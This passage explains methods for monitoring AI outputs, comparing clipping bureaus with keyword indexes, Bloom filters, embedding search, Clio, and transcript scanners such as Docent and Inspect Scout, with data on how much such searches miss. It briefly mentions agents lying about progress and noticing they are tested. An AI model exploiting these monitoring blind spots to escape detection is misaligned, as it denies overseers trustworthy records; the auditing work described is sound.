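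He required evidence of a killing beyond rumour and generally at least three attackers acting outside the law. The attackers also had to claim to be punishing some offence, so his total leaves out people whom white mobs killed indiscriminately during riots. Monroe Work Today's *Bibliography* sets out these rules and compares them with later ones. Definitions explain some of the differences between lists. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal organisation in Alabama, requires only two attackers. Its *Lynching in America* reports several hundred more lynchings than the most comprehensive earlier work, but the organisation also searched local newspapers and court records, so it is hard to know how much of the increase comes from the wider definition.

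The Tuskegee list made later checks possible. The sociologists Stewart Tolnay and E. M. Beck combined it with lists from the Chicago Tribune and the civil rights organisation NAACP, then verified the cases in ten Southern states. Beck later added Virginia, and De Fazio and six students checked the Virginia cases in local papers. Of the 109 victims listed for Virginia between 1877 and 1927, six had not been lynched. Two were the owners of a store that had burned down. Another was John Dozier, a white farmer. When his neighbours opened fire, he escaped with slight wounds, but they killed a Black man who worked for him.

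All six were white, so the correction lowered the white share of Virginia's victims from 24% to 19%. This matters because defenders of lynching had cited white victims as proof that it was not about race. De Fazio suggests that national newspapers had little incentive to follow up such stories, whereas local ones often followed up. We cannot infer from one state's errors how many the Tuskegee total contains, and some of the Virginia cases date from before the first year of the Tuskegee count.

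Seguin and Rigby (2019), in *National Crimes*, did similar work for the 38 mainland states that Tolnay and Beck had left out. They confirmed 1,319 victims from earlier data and found only 15 new ones, according to Princeton University. The small number is weak evidence that the old lists were nearly complete, because Seguin and Rigby started from those lists. Killings that every earlier compiler had missed would also have been the hardest for them to find.

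Digitized newspapers make it easier to start from whole pages. Starting with about 4,500 documented lynchings, Capital News Service, a student news service in Maryland, spent nearly a year using computers to analyse scans of historical newspapers. A scanned page preserves an article's position and the items around it, which a clipping lost. Researchers can also count the issues that didn't report a killing.

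## How can a computer match thousands of standing orders against a stream of text?

A digitized archive stores documents and runs each new query over all of them. A clipping bureau worked in the opposite direction, storing standing orders and checking each new newspaper against them all. In *Building the News Search Engine*, a talk about the financial data company Bloomberg, Aiyengar calls this second kind of matching "searching turned upside down", because the task is to find which of millions of stored searches match one document.

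An auditor of AI outputs may need both an archive search for last year's transcripts and a standing order for tomorrow's. A computer avoids most of the work by organising the fixed side in advance, which means the transcripts for an archive search and the standing orders for incoming text.

### Indexing the documents

To make an archive searchable, a program usually builds an *inverted index*, which works like the index at the back of a book. *A first take at building an inverted index* (2008), part of a textbook on text search, describes the steps. The program numbers the documents, splits them into words and reduces the words to a standard form, so that "countrymen" becomes "countryman". It then sorts the words alphabetically and lists the numbers of the documents that contain each word.

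Lecture slides by Schütze, in *Boolean Retrieval*, show three such lists:

- Caesar is in documents 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 16, 57, 132 and others;
- Brutus is in documents 1, 2, 4, 11, 31, 45, 173 and 174;
- Calpurnia is in documents 2, 31, 54 and 101.

Suppose someone wants the documents that mention Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia. The program starts by comparing the first numbers in the Brutus and Caesar lists. If they are equal, it keeps that document and moves to the next number in both lists. Otherwise it moves ahead only in the list with the smaller number. Up to document 132, where the slide cuts off Caesar's list, this gives 1, 2 and 4. The program then removes 2, which is on Calpurnia's list, and gets the answer, 1 and 4, without opening any documents.

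A clipping service could use the same method, but every day it would have to build an index of the new documents and run thousands of standing orders against it, even though most would find nothing.

### Luhn's profiles

In *A Business Intelligence System* (1958), the IBM researcher Hans Peter Luhn proposed an automatic clipping service for use within organisations. He wrote that organisations tended to circulate information broadly to be on the safe side, which swamped the recipients with paper. Under his plan for "selective dissemination", a machine would send each new document only to the people or departments likely to need it.

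Each recipient would first write a description of its work and the information it needed. The machine would derive a *profile* from this description, a pattern based largely on the most frequent words. It would derive the same kind of pattern from every new document and compare it with all the profiles. If the document's pattern was similar enough to a recipient's profile, a printer at that recipient's desk would type the document's serial number, title and author. The recipient could then dial the serial number by telephone to get an abstract, and dial again for a photocopy of the whole document.

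A bureau's customer had to write in to change an order, but Luhn's profiles would update automatically, because each document a recipient accepted would add its pattern to the profile. The older a pattern was, the more closely a new document would have to match it, so past interests would gradually count for less. For archive searches, the same device would compare one query with all the stored documents.

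Much of this was still a plan, and Luhn acknowledged that automatic abstracting was at an early stage. But in *The Development of SDI Services*, East (1968) traces the selective dissemination services of the following decade, first at IBM and then elsewhere, to Luhn's paper.

### Indexing the standing orders

Comparing every document with every profile is practical for one company but slow for a public service. In November 1994, SIFT, a free service at Stanford University, had 13,381 subscriptions to posts on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. About 45,000 posts arrived each day, so checking each one against every subscription would have taken roughly 600 million comparisons a day.

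Yan and Garcia-Molina's *SIFT* describes a program that avoided comparing every post with every subscription by treating the subscriptions as documents and the posts as queries. The program used an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the subscriptions that contain it. When a post arrived, the program looked up only the words in that post, so it skipped any subscription that shared no words with the post.

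One example is a subscription for "fly fishing not underwater". Each wanted word in a post adds 1 to the post's score, and the unwanted word subtracts 1. To match, a post must score at least 2, the number of wanted words. A post that contains "fly" and "fishing" scores 2 and goes to the subscriber, but one that also contains "underwater" scores 1 and does not.

Subscribers could also weight the words in their orders and set a minimum score for the posts they received. Yan and Garcia-Molina preferred a minimum score to sending a fixed number of the best matches, which would omit relevant posts in busy periods and include irrelevant ones in quiet periods. Subscribers could test an order on a sample of old posts before placing it, which no clipping bureau is known to have offered.

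In a trial with 38,000 posts and 7,000 subscriptions, the whole job took about 6 hours, compared with 16 for the earlier version that indexed the posts. Sending the emails took almost 4 hours in both cases, so the matching alone fell from about 12 hours to a little over 2.

Even with a single subscription, the program took 85 minutes because it had to fetch all the posts over a network. Adding the other 6,999 subscriptions less than doubled that time. Romeike's bureau similarly had to read all its newspapers even for one client, and additional clients added relatively little work.

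The search company Flax developed Luwak, a program that uses this method, for media monitoring companies that followed large volumes of news. Luwak is now part of Lucene, a free search library. Apache Lucene's *Package org.apache.lucene.monitor* explains how the program avoids running most orders. If an order requires the phrase "the quick brown fox", any matching document must contain "quick", so the program can file the order under that word and run the full order only on documents containing the word.

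This resembles how a bureau's readers marked all construction news and its mailing clerks then compared it with the orders. A quick, broad test comes first, and a slower, more exact one follows. But the first test does not work for every order. Elastic's *Percolate query*, the manual for a similar tool, warns that the tool cannot extract words from some orders, such as those with wildcards ("great*" for any word that begins with "great"). The tool may then have to run the order on every document.

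These orders can be too complicated for a bureau reader to have memorised. One of Aiyengar's examples looks for stories from either of two sources, about Mexico or North Korea, with "Donald Trump" within five words of "great*" near the top, and excludes odd news. Some Bloomberg users write orders of 20,000 characters or more. Bloomberg's first prototype ran every stored search on every story and was too slow to use. According to Berlin Buzzwords' *Migrating a Real-time News Classification Engine to Luwak/Lucene* (2017), a conference abstract, the company was checking about a million stories a day against hundreds of thousands of rules that assign topics, in under 50 milliseconds per story on average.

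### Finding every keyword in one pass

Many standing orders are just lists of names and phrases. The simplest program would search the text separately for each name, so with 7,000 names it would go through each text 7,000 times.

Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, showed how to find all the names in one pass. Their method first combines the keywords into a branching diagram in which keywords that begin alike share a path. For example, "he", "his" and "hers" start on the same path, while "she" has its own. The program then reads the text letter by letter, keeping track of the longest run of letters, ending at the current one, that could be the beginning of a keyword.

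With the text "ushers", this happens:

| Letter read | Longest possible beginning of a keyword | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| u | none | none |
| s | s | none |
| h | sh | none |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | none |
| s | hers | hers |

At the letter *r*, the program has to leave the path for "she" because no keyword begins with "sher". It does not go back in the text, because when it built the diagram, it stored a link from "she" to "he", the longest ending of "she" that also begins a keyword. It follows this link, adds the *r* and continues with "her".

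Each letter the program reads lengthens the current run by at most one letter, and each link it follows shortens the run by at least one, so it follows fewer links than it reads letters. A text of *n* letters therefore takes fewer than 2*n* steps, however many keywords there are. "Ushers" takes seven steps, one for each of its six letters and one for the link.

Aho and Corasick tried the method in a library search program at Bell Laboratories. It cut computing time from 47 minutes to 11 with 15 keywords, and from 76 minutes to 13 with 24 keywords. The nine extra keywords added about half an hour to the old method's time and two minutes to the new one's.

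A bureau's readers may forget rare subjects, but the program finds "vampire" just as reliably after five years in which the word never appeared. It can't distinguish between a word's different meanings, though, and it can make errors that no human reader would. For example, it finds the keyword "ion" inside "motion". Bell's program let users require a space or punctuation mark on each side of a keyword. This excludes "motion", but Mr Levy would still receive news about tax levies.

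### Checking for copied passages

A newspaper that wants to find its own articles in a chatbot's outputs can't predict which sentences the model will reproduce, so its standing order has to cover all of them. One way to do this is to split every article into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and check whether any eight-word sequence in an output matches one of them. A large newspaper archive may contain a billion such sequences.

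A *Bloom filter*, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, makes this check without storing the sequences. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, a program computes several *hashes*, or short fingerprints, of its text. Each hash gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit at that position to 1.

Suppose a sequence from an article gives positions 3, 7 and 9, so the program sets those bits to 1. To check a sequence from an output, the program computes its positions in the same way. If they are 3, 8 and 9, and bit 8 is still 0, the sequence cannot be in the archive, because adding it would have set that bit. If all three bits are 1, the sequence is probably in the archive, but other sequences may have set those bits. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives, but it never misses a sequence in the archive.

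Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, derive the false positive rate for a filter with *m* bits, *n* stored sequences and *k* hashes for each sequence.

- One hash misses a particular bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*. After all *kn* hashes, the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), which is very close to e^(−*kn*/*m*).
- The bit is therefore 1 with probability 1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*).
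- A new sequence gives a false positive if all *k* of its bits are 1, which has a probability of about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

With 10 bits for each stored sequence and 7 hashes, the false positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or about 0.8%. At 10 bits each, a billion sequences would fit in 1.25 gigabytes. More hashes test more bits but also fill the row with more 1s, and the best number of hashes is about 0.69 times the number of bits per sequence. With 10 bits per sequence and a single hash, the rate would be 9.5%, according to a table in Cao's *Bloom Filters* (1998).

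The 0.8% error rate applies to each eight-word sequence, and a 300-word output contains 293 of them. Such an output would produce 2.4 false positives on average, and about 91% of outputs that long would have at least one. If a provider checked a million outputs a day and raised an alert for every hit, it would get more than 900,000 alerts even if no output had copied anything.

The system can avoid most false alerts by requiring several hits in a row. Five consecutive hits correspond to a copied passage of at least 12 words. If false positives occur independently, the chance of five in a row at any given place is about 4 in 100 billion, and a million outputs a day would produce one such false alert roughly every three months. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins consecutive hits in this way, using sequences of 25 characters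 after removing differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters.

Real matches can also be useless. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) found that 79% of 10-character sequences in part of a large text collection also occurred elsewhere in it, compared with 7.5% of 25-character sequences and 1.6% of 50-character sequences, which are about eight words long. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 8–15% of the text chatbots wrote in reply to ordinary requests overlapped with online passages of at least 50 characters. Many of these passages are probably stock phrases, too common for a newspaper to sue over. A newspaper could ask for longer matches, or keep only the rarest ones, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) does.

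The filter also can't identify which article a passage came from, because it stores only bits. For a code-writing model, *StarCoder* (2023) combined a 26-gigabyte filter, about 3% of the size of the training data, with a full search index. Users could check the filter for a quick first answer, then look for the source in the index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) matches outputs exactly against 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data without a filter, and shows the documents that contain each match. But a newspaper could give a provider a filter without handing over its articles. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) infers from the behaviour of OpenAI's chatbot that the company may already use a filter to block copied text.

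### A standing order for AI outputs

Suppose a regulator wants to know when a chatbot tells children how much of a painkiller to take. Its standing order could have four conditions:

1. the user's messages contain "I'm" or "I am" followed by a number from 10 to 17;
2. the output contains "ibuprofen", "paracetamol" or "acetaminophen";
3. the output contains a number within three words of "mg" or "tablets";
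4. the word "weeks" does not come directly after the number in the first condition.

The fourth condition excludes messages such as "I'm 16 weeks pregnant, can I take ibuprofen?", which are this order's equivalent of the reports about assault and battery. Excluding every message with the word "pregnant" would be simpler, but it would also remove messages from pregnant 16-year-olds, whom the regulator would want to know about.

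The first condition applies to the prompt and the others mostly to the output, so the program has to search whole transcripts. It can find all the words and phrases in one pass with Aho and Corasick's method, then check how they combine.

For each match, the regulator could receive the date and time, the model version, a conversation number and the sentences that matched, with the matching words highlighted. It could request the rest of the transcript if those sentences were not enough. Luhn designed his system in similar stages to save the recipient's time. Here the stages would also spare many users from having a stranger read their whole conversation. The provider should also report how many outputs it checked, so that the regulator could calculate what share of them matched.

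How many false alerts follow depends on what people write. The figures below are invented, for a provider that checks a million outputs a day:

| Conditions used | Alerts a day | Relevant | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (drug and dose) | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 | 3% |
| 1 to 3 (with stated age) | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All four (without "weeks") | 70 | 40 | 30 | 57% |

Requiring a stated age removes nearly all the false alerts, but also 20 relevant outputs in which the child gave no age or wrote it differently. The fourth condition removes no relevant outputs in this example. The 30 remaining false alerts might come from short stories, translations, or adults who pasted in a child's message, and more keywords would probably not remove many of them.

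At two minutes per alert, one person can read all 70 in under two and a half hours. At three billion outputs a day, the total OpenAI's 2025 figure implies, the same order would produce 210,000 alerts, 90,000 of them false. Reading the false ones alone would take 375 people eight hours a day. The regulator could instead have the order run on a random sample of one output in 3,000, so that one person could read the alerts. That would be enough to estimate how often the chatbot gives children such advice, but it would miss nearly all the children who receive it.

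## How much do keyword searches miss, and do newer methods miss less?

To write the standing order on painkillers, the regulator had to guess which words a chatbot would use. The order would miss an output that told a child to "take two Nurofen", because it contains neither the drug's generic name nor the word "tablets", and the regulator would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Nobody measured how much the clipping bureaus' readers missed, but researchers have measured how much keyword searches miss, mostly using lawyers' documents.

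### A search that satisfied the lawyers

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program called STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, used in the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. They had said they needed more than 75% of the relevant documents, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found that many.

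Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. Every document that the worst search returned was relevant, so the lawyer could not have told from the results that the search had missed anything.

To find missed documents, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain them. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that their own searches had missed these documents. The researchers didn't sample the rest of the collection, which may have held more missed documents, so the 20% average is a maximum.

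Poor searching by the paralegals doesn't seem to explain the low recall. Some combination of words would have retrieved almost any set of documents, but the searcher had to find it. Blair and Maron compared this to selling someone a combination lock without telling them the combination. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the searches, recall averaged 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance with so few searches.

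The 20% comes from one lawsuit with two lawyers, so it isn't a general figure for keyword search. The reasons for the misses were much less specific to that case.

### Why the right words are hard to guess

One request concerned an accident. The paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names, but many documents called it an "event", "incident", "problem" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it opened with "We all know why we're here" instead of naming it. Critics often wrote "accident", while people who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation".

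Another search was for "trap correction". Some documents used "wire warp" for the same thing, and others used "shunt correction system". Its inventor had called it the "Roman circle method", and documents about tests in another city used "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours following these names and stopped because they ran out of time, so there may have been more names. Some documents relevant to "steel quantity" gave only the numbers of girders and beams. Misspellings such as "guage" hid other relevant documents.

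The lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when judging whether a document in front of them was relevant, but they couldn't list in advance the words that all relevant documents would contain. This is even harder for an auditor looking for outputs that flatter the user, because flattery rarely includes the word "flattery" or any other word that ordinary praise doesn't.

Broader searches would have found more, but some single words retrieved over 10,000 documents, so the paralegals required additional words. Each one excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron give an example with two words. Suppose the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of the second, which appears in 60%. The chance that the search finds a given relevant document is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6%. If the search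 requires five words and every probability is 70%, the chance is 0.7^10, or 2.8%.

This calculation probably overstates how much a search misses. It treats the words as independent, although words on the same subject tend to appear together, and it covers a single query, although the paralegals ran many. But it shows how an order with four or five sensible conditions can miss most of what it was meant to find.

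### Searches that two sides negotiated

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and they sometimes negotiate which search terms to use. In 2006 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a Legal Track to measure how well these searches worked. Lawyers wrote complaints against invented companies and negotiated searches of 6.9 million real documents that tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement.

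Tomlinson (2008), in *Experiments with the Negotiated Boolean Queries*, quotes the bargaining over one request, for scientific studies of indoor air quality and health:

- the defendant offered documents with "health effect" within 10 words of "air quality";
- the plaintiff wanted any document with a word such as "science", "study" or "research" and either "air quality" or "health", which matched 858,700 documents;
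- they settled on the plaintiff's research words, plus "air quality" within 15 words of "health".

In 2007 the final queries found 22% of the relevant documents on average, and the plaintiffs' versions found at least 32%. Tomlinson suspects that the plaintiffs didn't realise how much they were giving up. The next year's results were similar, according to Oard, Hedin and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*. These are averages over 26 requests:

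| Query | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's offer | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| Final agreement | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

The compromise improved precision by only five percentage points and missed nearly half of the relevant documents that the plaintiff's query would have found, but it left the plaintiff with less than a fifth as many documents to read. Recall for the final queries ranged from 0.1% to 88%, so the average is a poor guide to any single search.

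Bad scans explain some of the missed documents. For a request about cigarette marketing in shops, Oard and colleagues estimated how accurately a computer had converted the scanned pages to text. The estimated accuracy averaged 73% for relevant documents that at least one team found and 46% for those that every team missed. AI logs have no scanning errors, though users do misspell words.

Some teams did far better than the negotiated queries. On the marketing request, a company called H5 found 62% of the relevant documents, and 81% of the documents it returned were relevant. The final negotiated query found 7% of the relevant documents. H5 had spent 485 minutes questioning the lawyer who decided what counted as relevant, and no other team on that request used more than 105. This one result doesn't show whether H5 did better because of those conversations or because of its skill, but it makes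 sense that the conversations helped, since the request didn't define a marketing "campaign".

At the 2009 track, H5 and a team from the University of Waterloo handled five requests for emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, and people read at most about 4% of the collection for any request. Waterloo adapted a method from spam filtering, in which a program learns from documents that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant, so the searchers no longer had to think of every word themselves. The 77% recall is far above the 24% of the year before, though emails and tobacco papers are too different for a direct comparison.

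### Searching by meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even if they share no words. To search, a program computes the embedding of the query and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to it. It usually measures closeness by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

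Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With three invented ones, a search for "accident" might look like this:

| Text | Embedding | Closeness to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "accident" | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | |
| "last week's unfortunate situation" | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.96 |
| "last week's lunch menu" | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 |

The program would rank the text about the "unfortunate situation" well above the lunch menu, although neither contains the word "accident". This would have helped the paralegals, but representing each text as a single list of numbers limits what a search can return.

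Embeddings of only two numbers would place each document on a clock face. Suppose four documents sit at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, and the search returns the two closest to the query. A query between 12 and 3 returns those two documents. No query returns only 12 and 6, because wherever the query falls, 3 or 9 is at least as close as one of them. Moving the documents to other positions doesn't help, because the search can only return neighbours. With a third number, the documents could sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair is adjacent, so a search could return any pair.

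Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose there are *n* documents, and all embeddings have *d* numbers and length 1. If every possible set of *k* documents has a query that scores all of them higher than all the other documents, by a margin of at least 2γ, then the number of such sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^*d*.

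The proof is short:

- Take two different sets. Some document X is only in one of them, and some document Y is only in the other. The query for X's set must score X above Y by at least 2γ, and the query for Y's set must do the reverse.
- This is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap.
- All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* of them, which is the same as (1 + 1/γ)^*d*.

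With a million documents and γ at 0.1, 12 numbers per embedding might be enough to return every possible pair of documents, but returning every possible set of 100 takes at least 425 numbers, and every possible set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Web search embeddings usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

These are minimums, and embeddings need more numbers in practice. When Weller and colleagues had a computer optimize embeddings without requiring them to represent language, the embeddings still needed more than four times the minimum to return every pair from 100 documents. Extending the trend, they estimate that embeddings of 4,096 numbers could return every pair from about 250 million documents. A chatbot with billions of outputs a day would pass that within hours. No auditor wants every possible pair, though, and the proof doesn't identify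 which searches fail. The risk is greatest for orders that join otherwise unrelated texts, such as "flattery, or wrong tax advice, but only to teachers".

### What happened in a simple test

Weller and colleagues also built a test from 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each of the 1,000 queries took the form "who likes apples?" and had two correct answers. The best embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the correct answers among their first 100 results. An ordinary keyword method came close to a perfect score.

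The keyword method's advantage depended on the wording. In a version with 46 descriptions, the researchers replaced the words for the liked things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The keyword method's score fell by more than 89%, and one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%. The two kinds of search fail on different texts, so running both and combining the results is safer than choosing one.

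The proof does not fully explain the failures. Embeddings of 12 numbers can represent all the answers in the 46-description version, yet models using embeddings of thousands of numbers got many wrong. Weller and colleagues suspect further weaknesses in how the models work. Training one model on similar questions raised its recall in the first ten results only from almost zero to 2.8%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the texts themselves, did much better. It received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. It could compare each question with the words of each description, instead of with a list of numbers computed in advance. But a provider's log is too long to fit in a single prompt, as these 46 short descriptions did.

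It takes less computation to pick out candidates with a keyword or embedding search and run a model only on those. The search has to be broad, because the model can't identify relevant outputs that the search misses, just as a bureau's readers couldn't find items in papers it didn't receive.

### Letting a model read the conversations

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses models to summarise conversations in bulk. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that works without anyone having to write a list of words:

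1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. A program computes embeddings of the summaries and puts similar ones into groups, called clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, which staff can browse on a map.

Clio found a network of accounts used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a standing order for bad outputs would have missed them. The pattern appeared only when the conversations were clustered together.

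A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a run on 20 million would have cost about $9,800. At the TREC assessors' speed of 21.5 documents an hour, one person working full-time would need more than 400 years to read 20 million documents.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe the main uses of a chatbot, at least when conversations fit the headings neatly. It provides little evidence about rare cases, because if 20 of those conversations had concerned a serious danger and Clio had misfiled all of them, its accuracy would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

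Clio's privacy rules also remove rare cases on purpose. The models that write the summaries are told to leave out private details. The system then discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. If a provider sampled one million of 300 million conversations, a kind of output that occurred in 14,700 of the 300 million would appear about 49 times in the sample, and Clio would drop it with that cutoff.

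In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. But the full title of *CLIOPATRA* refers to "extracting private information" from such summaries, so a provider can't assume the rules solve the privacy problem just because they reduce what an auditor can see.

For its own safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. An outside auditor who received only the protected results would have a weaker search than the provider's. Even the unprotected version looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss a single extreme case and cannot prove that something is absent.

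Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags in each cluster. The classifiers had flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, but wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The 31% is not a recall rate, because some of the role-play was presumably harmless and the model's ratings could also be wrong. Staff can still use the comparison to choose which conversations to check by hand.

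### Scanners for agents' transcripts

An AI agent that works on a task for hours produces far more text than a chat does. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single transcript can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports 6,390 transcripts from one set of safety tests, many of them over 10,000 words long. If every transcript had been 10,000 words long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken 4,260 hours.

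*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this problem from the research organisation Transluce. The user writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model applies the question to each transcript separately, and a later step groups the answers, for instance by cause. The model has the question and the whole transcript together, which avoids the limits of embeddings. A newer part of the tool, *Docent Agent*, writes a report that cites the transcripts behind each claim, so readers can check the claims much as they would use the slip on a clipping.

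The UK's AI Security Institute worked with the company Meridian Labs on *Inspect Scout*, a similar open-source tool. Its searches are called scanners. A scanner can look for fixed text patterns or use a model to judge, for example, whether an agent has realised that it is being tested. Users can compare a scanner's results with examples labelled by people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several models review each transcript and rate, from 1 to 10, how confident they are in each problem they find. Its published results included only problems with an average rating of at least 5. If one model rates a problem 8 and another rates it 1, the average is 4.5 and the problem is left out. A lower cutoff would include it but would also let in more false alarms.

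Labelled examples can be used to measure a scanner's recall, but the result depends on how the examples were found. Suppose a team collects 50 cases of agents lying about their progress by searching for "I lied" and similar phrases. A scanner that catches 45 of them has 90% recall for agents that admit the lie in words like these. It may do much worse with agents that never mention the lie. To cover those agents too, the labelled set would need cases from a random sample, or cases planted without regard to wording.

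We know of no published recall rate for these scanners on ordinary users' logs, and a rate for one question would not apply to another. Newer tools make it easier to confirm what a scanner has found. Transect, which the AI Security Institute announced in October 2026, helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript. This should improve precision, but it can't find transcripts that nobody opened.

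### Estimating what a search left out

An auditor can estimate recall for any search, old or new, by checking a random sample of the transcripts it did not return. But relevant transcripts may be so rare that the sample contains none. Legal Track, TREC (2007) gives the example of 700 relevant documents among 7 million. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 relevant documents on average, so about nine samples in ten would contain none.

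Suppose a search of 20 million transcripts finds 600 relevant ones. An auditor then reads 100,000 drawn at random from the rest and finds none that are relevant. This doesn't prove that the search was nearly complete.

If a share *p* of the remaining transcripts is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that gives an empty sample a 5% chance. For large samples, this is very close to 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. An empty sample of 100,000 transcripts therefore gives a limit of 3 in 100,000, or up to 600 missed transcripts among the nearly 20 million remaining. The search found 600, so its recall may be as low as 50% (600 out of 1,200).

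The limit depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| Transcripts sampled, none relevant | Missed transcripts, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 600 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 91% |

The true recall may be much higher than these minimums. If the sample of 100,000 contained one relevant transcript, the best estimate would be that the search missed 200, for a recall of 75%, but it could have missed up to about 950, which would mean a recall of 39%.

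At 21.5 transcripts an hour, one person would need over two years of full-time work to read 100,000. A model could do it in far less time, but its misses would weaken the result. If it detects only 80% of relevant transcripts, finding none in the sample allows for up to 750 missed ones instead of 600, and the minimum recall falls to 44%.

Human mistakes can also distort the estimates, especially when relevant items are rare. For the marketing request in 2008, volunteers judged 1,579 of the 5.7 million documents that no team had selected, and marked 111 as relevant. After the teams appealed, the lawyer in charge reduced that number to 60, which lowers the estimate of relevant documents that every team missed from about 401,000 to about 217,000. An auditor should therefore have a second person check every item in the sample that was marked relevant, and some of those marked irrelevant.

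Sampling more heavily where misses are likely also helps. Suppose 200,000 of the unreturned transcripts ranked just below the cut-off in an embedding search. The auditor reads 20,000 of these and finds 10 relevant ones, which suggests about 100 in that group. Recall is then probably no higher than 600 out of 700, or 86%. This sample can't rule out misses elsewhere, just as Blair and Maron's couldn't. Together with the random sample of 100,000, which contained no relevant transcripts, it puts the search's recall between about 50% and 86%.

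## What does generated text lack that a newspaper had?

An auditor whose search turns up a troubling output may have to convince others that the model wrote it. Anyone who doubted a clipping could check it against the newspaper issue named on its slip. That check depended on several properties of a printed issue, and most outputs have few of them.

A newspaper's text was fixed once it was printed, since nobody could recall and alter every copy. An AI output is stored in a database, and whoever runs the database can change or delete it. Each issue of a newspaper also carried its date and sometimes its edition. A provider's log presumably has the time and the model version, but the user often sees only a product name such as ChatGPT, which stays the same when the provider replaces the model behind it.

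Thousands of people had identical copies of a newspaper, and many of them could notice a mistake. When two people ask a chatbot the same question, each gets a new text, and a mistake in one may not appear in the other.

A newspaper also had a named publisher who answered for its contents. An AI model's provider is usually just as easy to identify, but responsibility for the output is harder to assign because the user wrote the prompt and another company may have built the product and added its own instructions. Finally, libraries kept their own copies of newspapers, whereas the company whose model produced an output usually holds the only complete record of it. In a dispute over harm, one of the parties therefore holds the main evidence.

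### Why asking again does not bring an output back

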